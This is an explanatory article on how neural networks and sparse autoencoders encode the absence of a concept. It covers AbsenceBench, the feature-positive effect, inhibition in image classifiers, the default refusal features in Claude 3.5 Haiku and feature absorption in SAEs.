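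For a complement feature, top examples can be misleading. Suppose a latent fires on every token outside quotation marks because it gets a constant +2, and −5 when the token is inside a quotation. Its activation is then 2 on a recipe, a tax form and a line of Python, and the top 20 examples are an arbitrary choice among thousands of tied texts. An explainer that looks for something they have in common will find either nothing or a coincidence.

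Now suppose cooking terms add 0.5 to the latent's activation. The top 20 texts may now all be recipes, making "cooking" the obvious label for a latent that is active on nearly all text. Sampling across the whole activation range would correct that mistake, since tax forms and Python would reappear. But the examples would then look like a random sample of the corpus, and the only clue would be where the delimiters stop. In a news report with a quotation, the delimiters would surround everything except the quoted words. This clue is fairly visible, and better than any available for the city latent, but it helps only if the explainer considers the unmarked text.

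### Would the explainer notice?

A pipeline could include the right evidence and still produce the wrong label if language models are bad at noticing what is missing. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested this ability by giving models an original document and a copy with about 10 percent of the lines or numbers removed, then asking them to list what was missing. The 4,302 tasks used poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub, and averaged about 5,000 tokens each, including both versions and the instructions. The benchmark scored answers by F1, which is high only if a model lists most of the missing items and few others.

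Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average score of the 14 models, at 71.2 percent, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 69.6 percent. Both used extended reasoning. GPT-4o averaged 42.0 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B, a later version of the model that Paulo and colleagues used as their explainer, averaged 30.6 percent. Scores varied widely by kind of document. Claude scored 96 percent on number sequences and 40 percent on code changes, and no model scored higher on code changes.

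Finding something extra was far easier than finding something missing. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter into poems at the same rate, the three models they tried scored around 99.5 percent at finding them. In code changes, the scores were at least 86.2 percent. Long documents and many small changes therefore don't fully explain the difficulty of finding what is missing.

Fu and colleagues suspect that the attention mechanism is the cause, because a deleted line has no position for the model to attend to. To test this, they put the words "missing line" in angle brackets wherever they had deleted something. Claude's average without extended reasoning rose from 66.9 to 83.3 percent, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5 to 52.1, and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. These gains support the explanation but don't prove it, because the marker also shows the model exactly where to look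 in the original.

These scores are a poor guide to current models. All the models tested date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and Fu and colleagues tried only two prompts. They also point out that a simple program can solve the task, so a model that can write and run code should have little trouble with it. However, many existing labels come from models of that generation or older. Extended reasoning improved the results of Gemini and Claude only modestly and used about 8,000 more tokens per task, which would be expensive for anyone labeling millions of latents.

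Labeling is harder than AbsenceBench in one respect, because the explainer has no original to compare with. It would have to know roughly which cities an ordinary sample of text mentions and notice that two of the most common are missing from the snippets. Fu and colleagues tested only literal deletions and expect subtler kinds of absence to be harder. Labeling is easier in another respect, because the explainer only has to notice one gap that persists across all the snippets rather than recover dozens of separate lines. The experiment with placeholders also suggests a way to make the task easier. If the prompt listed "New York" with an activation of 0, the explainer would have text to attend to instead of a gap.

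Animals and people have a similar difficulty, which psychologists call the feature-positive effect. In a typical experiment, a pigeon can peck at a green light on every trial, and on some trials the light has a small white square on it. Sainsbury (1969), in *The Role of Distinguishing Features in Discrimination Learning*, found that pigeons learned the difference when the distinguishing feature marked the trials with food but not when it marked the trials without food, even though both arrangements contain the same information. The effect also appears in other species and with other kinds of signal, but it isn't universal and can reverse when the feature is large.

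People also have trouble learning rules based on absence. Tufts University's *Concepts* describes a classroom exercise in which students look at pairs of numbers, choose the "correct" one and immediately find out whether they were right. The vast majority work out the rule within ten trials if a feature's presence makes a number correct, but students almost certainly won't work it out in 20 if the rule depends on the feature's absence.

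The city latent is a harder version of the problem. "U.S. city" is like the green light, which is on during every trial, and "New York" is like a white square that appears only when there is no food. The standard explanation for the pigeons is that they attend to whatever best predicts food. When the square marks the trials without food, the best predictor is the green light, which can't distinguish those trials from the ones with food. An explainer told to describe what the activating examples have in common would make a similar mistake by settling on "U.S. cities".

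Hearst and Wolff (1989), in *Addition versus deletion as a signal*, asked whether this explanation is sufficient. In the usual design, the pauses between trials have neither light nor food, so anything visible is a better sign of food than anything missing. They removed the pauses and kept the green light on throughout. Food became available when the square appeared for some pigeons and when it disappeared for others, so the two signals were equally informative. By the fourth day of training, all seven birds in one group that had to respond to the square's appearance made at least 90 percent of their pecks in the right periods, compared with only one of the seven that had to respond to its disappearance. Presence seems to be easier to learn from than absence even when both predict food equally well.

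A pigeon learns by trial and error over days, while a language model reads a prompt once, so the parallel doesn't establish that explainers share this bias. But the pigeons and students saw both kinds of trial and got feedback on each, whereas most explainers never receive the cases where the feature is inactive. The birds that had to learn from the square's disappearance did improve over the 20 days of training, but more slowly. An explainer given the inactive cases might likewise need more of them, or clearer marking, before it wrote an exception into a label.

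## How do neural networks compute a response to something missing?

The city latent is inactive on a sourdough recipe because nothing excites it, but it is inactive on "New York" because something cancels the excitation. If there is a canceling signal, researchers can look for it, change it, and check whether the latent activates. Most of the detailed work on such signals concerns image classifiers. The best evidence from language models comes from a narrower case, in which a model declines to answer questions about unfamiliar people.

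### Positive drive and a negative weight

Hesse and colleagues write their definition of encoded absence as an inequality. Let $C_B$ be 1 if the concept B is in the input and 0 if it isn't, and let $x$ be the rest of the input. A unit $j$ with activation $f_j$ encodes the absence of B in the context $x$ if

$$f_j([x, C_B = 1]) < f_j([x, C_B = 0]).$$

The definition is causal because it concerns the effect of adding B. It also depends on context, so a unit may encode the absence of B in some inputs but not others.

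To build such a unit, a network needs a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects B. It also needs a source of positive drive, because without one the unit would stay at zero whether or not B was present. Hesse and colleagues describe three possible sources: another concept, an average over the previous layer, and a constant (the bias).

The kind of feature depends on where the drive comes from. In the invented city latent, it comes from "U.S. city", which makes the latent an exception feature. If the drive comes from a constant, the unit isn't restricted to a category and becomes a complement feature, like the latent that fires on every token outside quotation marks. An average over the previous layer would presumably act much like a constant, as long as that layer is active on most inputs.

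*Computer Simulation of Neural Networks Using Spreadsheets* (2018) describes a unit devised by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who modeled neurons as logical devices in the 1940s. The unit fires only if one neuron has just fired and another, inhibitory neuron has not. McCulloch and Pitts gave no example of a plain "not", which would have needed some other source of excitation.

In a layer that normalizes its activations, a detector of B could also excite every unit except $j$, so that $j$'s activation would shrink relative to the others without any negative weight. A unit whose activation can go below zero could represent the presence of B with positive values and its absence with negative values, or the reverse.

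### Two small networks

Hesse and colleagues built a small motion detector by hand, copying one found in fruit flies. The fly's detector responds to rightward motion when there is no leftward motion. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so the detector helps the fly distinguish an approaching predator from something that is only moving right.

The artificial version receives two consecutive video frames. Its first layer measures rightward and leftward motion separately. One output, the detector, multiplies the rightward signal by 1 and the leftward signal by −1, then adds the results. The other output averages the two signals. If both signals have strength 1, the detector's total is 0 and the average is 1. If the leftward signal then drops to 0, the detector's total rises to 1 and the average falls to 0.5.

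The researchers then applied two standard explanation methods. *Attribution* estimates how much each part of an input contributed to an output. *Feature visualization* shows the inputs that activate a unit most, either by selecting them from a dataset or by generating them. Both methods worked for the averaging output. For the detector, both showed only rightward motion, as they would for a unit that ignores leftward motion.

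Hesse and colleagues trained another small network to sort images by whether they contained a green pixel, to test whether it would learn such a unit by itself. Every image had 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels on a black background, and half also had one green pixel. The output for "no green pixel" learned a positive weight from a channel responding to red and blue, and a negative weight from a channel responding to green. This is the same construction, with the other colors providing the positive input. Adding a green pixel lowered the output's average from 0.22 to −0.11.

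Standard attribution for this output highlighted only the red and blue pixels. A reader would conclude that the network recognizes images without green by their red and blue pixels, although images with green have just as many. A third kind of explanation, which finds the smallest swap between two images that changes the answer, identified the green pixel. But the swap changes the answer whether the network relies on the pixel's presence, its absence or both, so this method doesn't show which.

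The network's output for "green pixel" also had negative weights from the red and blue channels, so it encoded the absence of red even though the amount of red carries no information about the answer. A unit's inhibitors can therefore include concepts irrelevant to its function, and a label that listed them all could be accurate but confusing.

### Looking for what switches a unit off

Hesse and colleagues propose a change to each of the standard methods. *Minimization* looks for the inputs that lower a unit most, instead of those that raise it most:

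$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_x z_j(x),$$

where $z_j$ is the pre-activation of unit $j$, since a ReLU would hide the degrees of inhibition.

*Non-target attribution* computes the attribution for one class on images of other classes. Ordinary attribution for "Irish setter" uses pictures of Irish setters, which rarely contain a spaniel's snout. If a spaniel's snout counts against "Irish setter", the negative attribution will show up only in pictures that contain one.

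With these changes, both methods revealed the leftward motion and the green pixel. Neither modified method replaces the standard version, since minimization alone wouldn't show that the detector requires rightward motion. Negative attributions can also be noise, so Hesse and colleagues checked theirs by inserting the suspected concept into an image that lacked it and confirming that the output fell.

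The researchers tested the idea on three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. VGG19 and ResNet-50 are convolutional networks, and ViT-B/16 is a transformer, the type of network that most language models use. For each unit in the last layer before classification, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a 48-by-48-pixel patch into a random corner of each, and measured the activation again. The table gives averages over all units.

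| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch | Most-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, a random patch lowered the average activation by about 10 percent, and a least-activating patch lowered it by 68 percent. The effect in the transformer was smaller, but the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable because the transformer's are for the lowest activation at any position in the image, not the average.

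Least-activating patches had a significantly different effect from random ones in all 512 units of VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 in the transformer. This difference also appeared in earlier layers of ResNet-50, though it was weaker in the middle of the network.

These counts need some caution because the researchers chose patches on which the unit's activation was low, so some drop in activation was likely when they pasted the patches into other images. The results show that nearly every unit has inputs that inhibit it, but not that each unit has an excluded concept that a person could name.

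This inhibition alone changes some of the network's answers. Hesse and colleagues took images that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, found the most important unit for each, and pasted eight of that unit's least-activating patches around the border. The answer changed in 84 percent of cases, compared with 8 percent for random patches. But a patch that shows part of another animal is also positive evidence for that animal, and most of the effect seems to come from such evidence. When the researchers allowed the patches only to lower activations, the answer changed in 8.2 percent of cases, compared with 3.5 percent for random patches.

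The inhibitors often came from closely related classes. One ResNet-50 unit that matters for recognizing Border collies responded to parts of their bodies and was inhibited by parts of Leonbergers, another dog breed. That resembles an exception feature, with dogs as the category and the Leonberger as the exception. However, the researchers hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches to make the pattern easier to see. For two of the units shown, the full set of eight contains several different concepts, so an accurate label might need a list of exceptions.

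### A bias that depends on absence

Hesse and colleagues also showed that overlooking an encoded absence can have practical consequences. In a public collection of skin lesion photographs, colorful patches often appear next to benign lesions, and a classifier can learn to rely on them. The researchers exaggerated the problem by putting a patch in every benign training image and in no malignant one.

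A common remedy adds a penalty during training whenever the attribution for the correct answer falls on the patch. This makes the network less likely to use the patch as evidence that a lesion is benign, but the network can still use the patch's absence as evidence that a lesion is malignant. Hesse and colleagues therefore also penalized the non-target attribution, which here is the patch's effect on the "malignant" output. The table shows the average accuracy over benign and malignant images.

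| Penalty during training | Patches on benign images, as in training | Patches on malignant images | No patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 2% | 51% |
| Presence of the patch | 92% | 41% | 77% |
| Presence and absence | 89% | 59% | 81% |

With both penalties, accuracy on images without patches matched that of a classifier trained without the bias, and Hesse and colleagues conclude that their method largely removed the bias. But when malignant lesions had patches (middle column), the network with both penalties still recognized only 43 percent of them, up from 17 percent with the usual penalty. In a vision transformer, the extra penalty raised average accuracy on these reversed images only from 56 to 60 percent.

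### Formulas that contain a NOT

Some automatic labelers can already write exceptions. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described units with logical formulas such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They studied a network that recognizes scenes, using photographs in which people had marked the regions that show each of 1,105 concepts. A unit counted as firing on a region if its activation there was in the top 0.5 percent. The labeler then searched for the formula whose regions best matched the unit's, using the score

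$$\text{IoU} = \frac{\text{area where both the unit and the formula apply}}{\text{area where at least one of them applies}}.$$

The search starts with single concepts, keeps the ten best formulas, extends each by adding another concept with AND, OR or NOT, and repeats. Single concepts had a mean score of 0.059, and formulas of up to ten concepts had 0.099, which is still low.

One unit behaves much like the city latent. The best single concept for it was "bullring". The longer formula includes pitches, courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields and railings, so the unit seems to respond to sports fields other than football fields. Of the 128 units that Mu and Andreas inspected, 88 had a meaningful formula, and ten of those formulas had the form "A and not B".

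The labeler can find exceptions because its score includes regions where the unit doesn't fire. If the unit doesn't fire on football fields, a formula that includes them scores lower, and adding "NOT football field" raises the score again. An explainer given only activating examples lacks this correction. The method requires a fixed list of concepts and a dataset in which someone has marked them all. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) replaces the human markings with a model's and computes AND NOT in the same way. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) extends the formulas beyond the strongest activations, since a formula for the top 0.5 percent can leave out most of what a unit does.

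Mu and Andreas also applied their automatic method to a text model, where it labeled one unit partly by a missing word. The model was a small network that judges whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it or does neither. They counted any activation above zero as firing, and their concepts were mostly individual words and parts of speech. Part of the unit's formula is that "man" appears in the first sentence but not in the second. The unit pushes the network toward answering "contradiction", for example when the first sentence describes a man pointing at a giant blackberry and the second describes a woman tearing down a giant display. The formula fits the unit loosely, with a score of 0.123, and the network predates today's language models.

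A NOT in such a formula means that the unit's strongest activations and the excluded concept rarely occur in the same place, but it doesn't show why. The unit for water that isn't blue might receive a negative signal from a detector of blue, or it might respond to a brown, muddy texture that blue water lacks, without any inhibition.

Hesse and colleagues compared the two ideas using only units for which the search had found a NOT. They pasted in either random patches or patches of the excluded concept, meaning the one after the NOT. In VGG19 the average activation was 2.53 with random patches and 2.51 with patches of the excluded concept, and in ResNet-50 it was 0.15 with both. The excluded concepts therefore had no inhibitory effect beyond that of a random patch.

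The comparison is a little unfair to the formulas, though. "Water AND NOT blue" describes a single region that is water and isn't blue, so a blue patch in the corner of the picture shouldn't affect whether a muddy river elsewhere fits the formula. Recoloring the river itself would be a closer test.

A label that uses "not" only to describe overlap is enough to predict when a unit will fire on inputs like those in the dataset. But predicting the effect of changing the input, or of switching off the detector of B, requires knowing whether B inhibits the unit.

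### Images that excite and inhibit a unit at once

Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Inhibition through Maximally Tense Images* that a network with a ReLU does not benefit from making a pre-activation as low as possible. Negative weights are useful when a unit would otherwise fire by mistake. A banana detector, for example, might need them to avoid firing on a duck's bill, which is also yellow and curved. Minimizing the detector's pre-activation could instead produce an input that would never have activated it anyway.

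Hamblin and colleagues tested whether people can make sense of the images that most inhibit a feature. The 48 participants saw six images that strongly excite a feature, then looked at nine others and picked the one that excites it most and the one that inhibits it most. They identified the exciting image well in early, middle and late layers. They were significantly better at identifying the inhibiting image in the first layer, where it is roughly the exciting image with its colors reversed, than in later layers. Hamblin and colleagues thought the pairings of exciting and inhibiting images in late layers looked arbitrary.

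This doesn't fit well with the related dog breeds that Hesse and colleagues found in a late layer. The difference may arise because they looked at units that matter for a particular class and chose the clearest patches by hand. Related breeds may also make sense to someone who knows which class the unit matters for, but be hard to guess from only the images that excite it.

Hamblin and colleagues suggest looking instead at *maximally tense images*, which excite and inhibit a unit at the same time. Let $h_i$ be the activation of unit $i$ in an earlier layer. Its contribution to the later unit is approximately

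$$s_i = h_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial h_i}.$$

The total excitation $E^+$ is the sum of the positive contributions, and the total inhibition $E^-$ is the sum of the absolute values of the negative ones. Both are high for a maximally tense image.

The invented city latent shows why this helps. On "Chicago", $E^+$ is 4 and $E^-$ is 0. On the recipe both are 0, and on "New York" they are 4 and 6. (Neither total includes the constant −1, because it doesn't come from an earlier unit.) Of the two silent texts, only "New York" produces excitation for inhibition to cancel. Ranking silent texts by how much excitation and inhibition they produce would put "New York" at the top and the recipe at the bottom.

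For a unit that detects curves, the method found some images in which one curve excited the unit and a curve of the opposite orientation elsewhere inhibited it. These images were easy to interpret. In other images, the excitation and inhibition came from the same spot, and it was much harder to see what caused each.

In superposition, the directions of different concepts overlap, so one concept slightly excites the detectors of others. Negative weights can cancel this interference. Hamblin and colleagues trained small networks to compute the absolute value of six independent numbers. With 12 hidden units, each number affected only its own output. With ten or fewer, a number also excited and inhibited unrelated outputs, and the two effects roughly canceled.

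Large values of both $E^+$ and $E^-$ can therefore indicate a real exception or just the removal of noise. The same thing appears to happen in full-size networks. In deep layers of an image classifier, many features had their highest combined excitation and inhibition on the same few images, such as dog faces, birds and emergency vehicles. Some of these images ranked in the top 100 for at least 15 of the 20 features sampled. So many features are unlikely to have dogs as an exception. If applied to the city latent, the method might return a few unrelated texts along with "New York", so someone would still have to check whether the supposed exception belongs to the category.

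### Refusal as a default in a language model

The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku are the clearest example in a language model of features that stay on until something suppresses them. Researchers at Anthropic traced how they work by asking the model which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays. The model apologized and said it could find no record of such a person.

Features that are active in almost any conversation between a person and the assistant excite the "can't answer" features, so the model's default is that it can't answer. A group of "unknown name" features also excites the "can't answer" features, and this group seems to be on by default whenever a name appears.

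For Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit both groups, and the model outputs "Basketball". The known-person features were inactive for Batkin, and attribution graphs leave out inactive features, so his graph couldn't show this inhibition. The researchers had to make another graph for a known person.

They then changed the features directly. Turning up the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin suppressed the refusal, and the model named an apparently random sport, in one case chess. Turning them down in the question about Jordan sometimes produced words that suggest uncertainty, such as "Hypothetical". Both results fit the proposed mechanism.

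Other results fit less well. Turning up the "unknown name" features in the question about Jordan did not make the model refuse. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' natural activations to have an interesting effect, so the researchers think they have found only part of the mechanism.

The same circuit may explain some hallucinations. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper that he did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the model recognized his name, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features even though the model could not correctly name one of his papers. Turning the "known answer" features down far enough made the model decline to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, none of these features was active and the model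 responded that it couldn't name a paper, but turning them up made it invent one.

Hallucinations about familiar subjects may be harder to train away. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes training models to refuse 1,000 questions they had answered wrongly. Models trained on questions whose wrong answers came with internal states specific to the subject refused only 33 percent of new questions of that kind. Models trained on the other questions, whose wrong answers came with internal states that resembled one another more, refused only 28 percent of new questions of the first kind. This is consistent with the Karpathy case, in which recognizing a subject interferes with refusing.

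The label "can't answer" describes these features' effect on the output and matches the texts on which they fire, where the assistant questions a premise or says it lacks information. A labeling pipeline would probably produce a similar one. But the label omits that the features are on by default and that a familiar name can switch them off, the two facts that explain the Karpathy error.

### Known and unknown names

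Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found related latents in smaller, open models. They collected the names of thousands of basketball players, films, cities and songs, and asked each model for facts about them. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They scored each latent by the share of known names on which it fired minus the share of unknown names, and also by the reverse. They chose the latents whose lowest score across the four types of name was highest.

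In Gemma 2 2B, one of the chosen latents fires on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelled "Michael Joordan". The first also fires on the film title "12 Angry Men", and the second on "20 Angry Men". These pairs work like replacing "Chicago" with "New York", since they change little besides whether the name is familiar. Ferrando and colleagues found the latents by comparing two sets of inputs, without relying on an automatic label.

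The latents also responded as expected to 283 songs released after the models' training data ends, although with many misses.

| Share of songs on which the latent fires | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Known" latent | 13.4% | 22% | 6% |
| "Unknown" latent | 76% | 55% | 53% |

In Gemma 2 2B, at least 41 percent of the songs activate neither the "known" latent nor the "unknown" latent. If the "unknown" latent fired whenever the "known" latent didn't, each column would add up to 100 percent. The "unknown" latent also fires on only about 0.5 percent of tokens in ordinary text, so it is far from a complement feature. The label "names, except familiar ones" is closer, but the latent fires less often than that label implies.

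To test whether the latents affect refusals, Ferrando and colleagues added a latent's direction to the activations of each model's chat version. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the "unknown" direction made the model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing the direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction slightly reduced refusals in Gemma 2 2B but did not reduce them in Llama 3.1 8B. The SAEs came from the base models, before any training to decline questions, so the later training probably used a distinction the models already had.

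These interventions were also strong, about twice the size of the model's own activations. For Leo Barnhorst, a player unknown to Gemma 2 2B, the unmodified model's output gave a made-up birthplace. With a moderate intervention, the output instead stated that the model had no access to such information, and the strongest interventions produced garbled text. A direction that can force a refusal at that strength may not be what normally causes refusals.

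Part of the effect may work through attention. Some attention heads retrieve facts about a name, and they attend more to names the model knows. Adding the "unknown" direction reduced this attention even for known names, which would make the answer harder to retrieve. The result was less reliable in Gemma 2 9B, where the top "unknown" latent had a significantly larger effect than a random latent in only one of ten comparisons, although the second-ranked latent did so in nine.

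None of this shows that familiarity inhibits the "unknown" latent. The latent might respond positively to signs of an unfamiliar name, such as an odd combination of tokens. Ferrando and colleagues ruled out the simplest version of this explanation, that the latent tracks how unpredictable a token is, because its activation has almost no correlation with token predictability. A labeler would want the same label either way, but there would be an inhibitor to find only if familiarity suppresses the latent.

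The default behavior may also vary between models. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, gave Qwen3-1.7B 784 factual questions. It answered 402 wrongly and refused 147. All the refusals were on questions about events after its training data ends, although it also got about two thirds of the obscure older questions wrong. Kazei interprets this to mean that the model gives a confident wrong answer by default when it lacks a fact, and that a cue that the question is too recent triggers a refusal.

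That is roughly the reverse of Claude 3.5 Haiku, where refusal is the default and knowledge suppresses it. Kazei found latents in Qwen3-1.7B for the openings of refusals, apologies and hedging, but none concentrated on wrong answers. If inventing an answer is the default behavior, there may be no latent for it that could be labeled.

### What carries over from images to text

The same basic construction is possible in language models, which also have positive and negative weights. The encoder of an SAE latent has both, along with a constant that can push the latent toward activating. The patch test also worked in a vision transformer, though less strongly. The experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku used the test that Hesse and colleagues recommend in general, which is to raise a suspected inhibitor and check that the response falls.

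The finding that all 512 units in VGG19 have inhibitors does not show how common such inhibition is in language models. Hesse and colleagues leave language models to future work, and no published study seems to have repeated their patch test on a large sample of language model latents. The work on Haiku covers one mechanism and a handful of prompts, which the researchers present as cases where their method succeeded.

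The test would need changes for language models. In an image, a patch can affect a unit's average response wherever it is placed. In most language models, a token can influence only itself and later tokens, so adding "New York" after "Chicago" can't change how the latent responds to "Chicago". Adding it earlier might change the meaning of the whole sentence. Replacing "Chicago" with "New York" is cleaner, but it also removes "Chicago", so one would have to try other cities too, to see how much an ordinary replacement lowers the activation.

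Minimization is less straightforward for a language model's neurons than for its SAE latents, because the rest of the network can often use a neuron's negative values. A text with a very low activation might therefore contain something the neuron detects with a negative sign, rather than something that inhibits it.

Suppression may also be harder to interpret than excitation in a language model. In their study of negation, Zhou and colleagues listed the output tokens that each important latent promoted and demoted most. The promoted tokens were related to a concept, while the demoted ones were mostly uninterpretable. Those lists show a latent's effect on the output, not what keeps it inactive, but they give reason to doubt that the most negative end of any ranking will be easy to label.

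Hesse and colleagues studied units in the network itself, but training an SAE can create exceptions that the network does not have. For example, the latent for words beginning with S is suppressed on "short", but searching the language model for the cause would find nothing, because the suppression exists only in the SAE.

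## Why do sparse autoencoders learn features with exceptions?

The gap at "short" lowers the SAE's training loss, and similar gaps lower it wherever a specific concept always comes with a more general one, so training tends to add these exceptions. Training also tends to remove complement features, such as a latent that fires on every token outside quotation marks, because a latent that is almost always active incurs a high sparsity penalty.

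### How a gap lowers the loss

Chanin and colleagues demonstrated the effect on artificial data with four features, represented by perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space. A "parent" feature was present in 25 percent of inputs, and each of the others in 5 percent. When the features occurred independently, an SAE with four latents learned one clean latent for each. The researchers then made one of the rarer features a "child" that appeared only with the parent, as "short" appears only with "starts with S". The latents for the two independent features stayed clean, but the parent's latent stopped firing whenever the child was present.

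The decoder direction of the child's latent now combined the child and parent features, so it could reconstruct both without the parent's latent. The table shows the number of active latents with and without this change.

| Input | Share of inputs | Active latents, no absorption | Active latents, absorption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent only | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Parent and child | 5% | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 75% | 0 | 0 |
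| Average | | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Many SAEs penalize the size of the activations (an L1 penalty) rather than the number of active latents, and here the saving is a little smaller. The parent and child directions are perpendicular and have length 1, so their sum has length √2. If decoder vectors must have length 1, the child's latent needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, to rebuild that sum. Without absorption, the two latents have a total activation of 2 on the same input. The average L1 cost therefore falls from

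$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 2 = 0.30$$

to

$$0.20 \times 1 + 0.05 \times \sqrt{2} \approx 0.27.$$

Reconstruction is perfect in both cases, so absorption lowers the sparsity penalty without adding reconstruction error. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the loss. Their proof lets the child's decoder vector grow longer than 1, which reduces the penalty to 0.25. The penalty falls steadily as the degree of absorption increases, so gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps that lower the loss, pushes toward full absorption.

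After absorption, the parent latent's encoder direction is the parent direction minus the child direction, while its decoder direction stays the same. The latent's pre-activation is 1 when only the parent is present and 1 − 1 = 0 when both are. The invented city latent works the same way.

An exception can show up in the record as a weak activation instead of a zero. When Chanin and colleagues let the parent's strength vary, its latent still fired at 0.22 on an input with both features at full strength, compared with 1.00 when the parent was alone. At a parent strength of 0.75, it didn't fire. In another test, the child appeared without the parent 5 percent of the time, and the parent's latent fired at 0.67 when both were present.

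Absorption also appeared in a BatchTopK SAE, which keeps only the largest activations in each batch of inputs and has no L1 penalty, so absorption doesn't depend on that penalty either. When the number of active latents is limited, using one latent for two features frees another to reconstruct something else.

### The latent for words that start with S

In the real example from Gemma-2-2B, the SAE reads from layer 3 and has about 16,000 latents, of which an average of 59 are active on each token. Latent 6510 detects words that start with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. On "short", latent 1085 fires instead, as it does on variants of the word such as "SHORT".

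To show that latent 1085 carries information about the first letter, Chanin and colleagues compared its decoder direction with that of a linear probe, the simple classifier that still detects the S in "short". The cosine similarity was 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short", latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly as latent 6510 typically does, so it contributes a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

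They then gave the model prompts that ask for a word's first letter, set one latent at a time to zero, and measured how much this lowered the correct letter's score relative to the average score of the other letters. For the word "short", zeroing latent 1085 lowered the relative score by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect disappeared when they removed the probe's direction from latent 1085 before repeating the test. So the model's answer depended on the "starts with S" part of latent 1085, not on what else the latent represents about the word.

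Absorption makes both latents harder to label. "Words that start with S" is too broad for latent 6510, and "the word 'short'" leaves out that latent 1085 also represents the starting letter. A more accurate label for latent 6510 would be "words that start with S, except those with a latent that has absorbed the letter". That description depends on the rest of the dictionary, so a labeler couldn't write it from text samples alone. The exceptions also needn't have anything in common, unlike New York and Los Angeles, which are both very large cities.

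### Measuring absorption

To measure absorption at scale, Chanin and colleagues had to distinguish it from ordinary *feature splitting*, in which several narrower latents divide up a general feature. For example, one SAE had a latent for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L". Each has a simple, accurate label, and together they cover the words that start with L.

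The researchers therefore looked for the latents that jointly detect a letter, adding one at a time for as long as the F1 score rose by more than 0.03. They then collected the words on which all of these latents were silent but the probe was correct. A word counted as a case of absorption if it met two conditions:

- The latent with the largest effect on the model's answer pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction, with a cosine similarity above 0.025.
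- Its effect exceeded that of the next latent by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly classified as starting with the letter.

The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested. Most were from Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2 models, and the rest were smaller sets they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The rate was higher in SAEs with more latents and in those with fewer latents active at once. It showed no clear pattern across layers, and the letters most affected varied widely between SAEs. An exception found in one SAE may therefore be missing from another for the same model.

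No SAE at any sparsity matched the probe at detecting first letters. With few active latents per token, the first-letter latents rarely fired on words with other first letters, but they missed many words that began with their own. With many active latents, they missed fewer words but fired on more wrong ones.

The absorption rate probably understates the problem because it leaves out words on which the main latent fires weakly and words for which several latents share the absorbed direction. The metric also doesn't work beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By then, attention has copied the first letter to the position where the model answers, so changing the original word's activations has little effect.

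SAEBench, by Karvonen and colleagues, extends the absorption metric to partial absorption, groups of absorbing latents, and all layers. In its comparison of SAEs with about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, absorption generally got worse as the dictionary grew, while the scores of automatic labels improved. Someone choosing an SAE by its label scores could therefore end up with one whose latents have more exceptions.

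Both versions of the metric cover only first letters, where the right answer is easy to check. There is no equally clear list of words for a concept like "mammal", so it is less certain how often absorption affects it. Absorption may be unusually common for first letters, because every English word has one and any latent for a single word can absorb it.

### What an optimal dictionary rules out

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) explains absorption as a consequence of a more general condition. It derives properties that must hold when no small change to the latents can lower the standard loss, with an L1 penalty, no negative activations and decoder vectors of length 1. One such property is that an optimal latent never turns on only while another is active.

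If an SAE has a latent for Labradors and a latent for dogs, the first would be on only when the second is, because every Labrador is a dog. The SAE can lower its loss by adding a little of the "dog" direction to the Labrador latent and reducing the dog latent's activation on Labradors to compensate. The dog latent is on for every Labrador, so its activation can always be reduced slightly without becoming negative. This works unless the two latents point in exactly the same direction, which would make them the same latent.

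The SAE can avoid this instability by splitting "dog" into separate breeds, with no general latent, or by keeping a general latent that doesn't activate on Labradors. In either case the latents become mutually exclusive, which the loss favors. Dorrell therefore treats absorption as a kind of splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others", which here means dogs that don't have their own latent.

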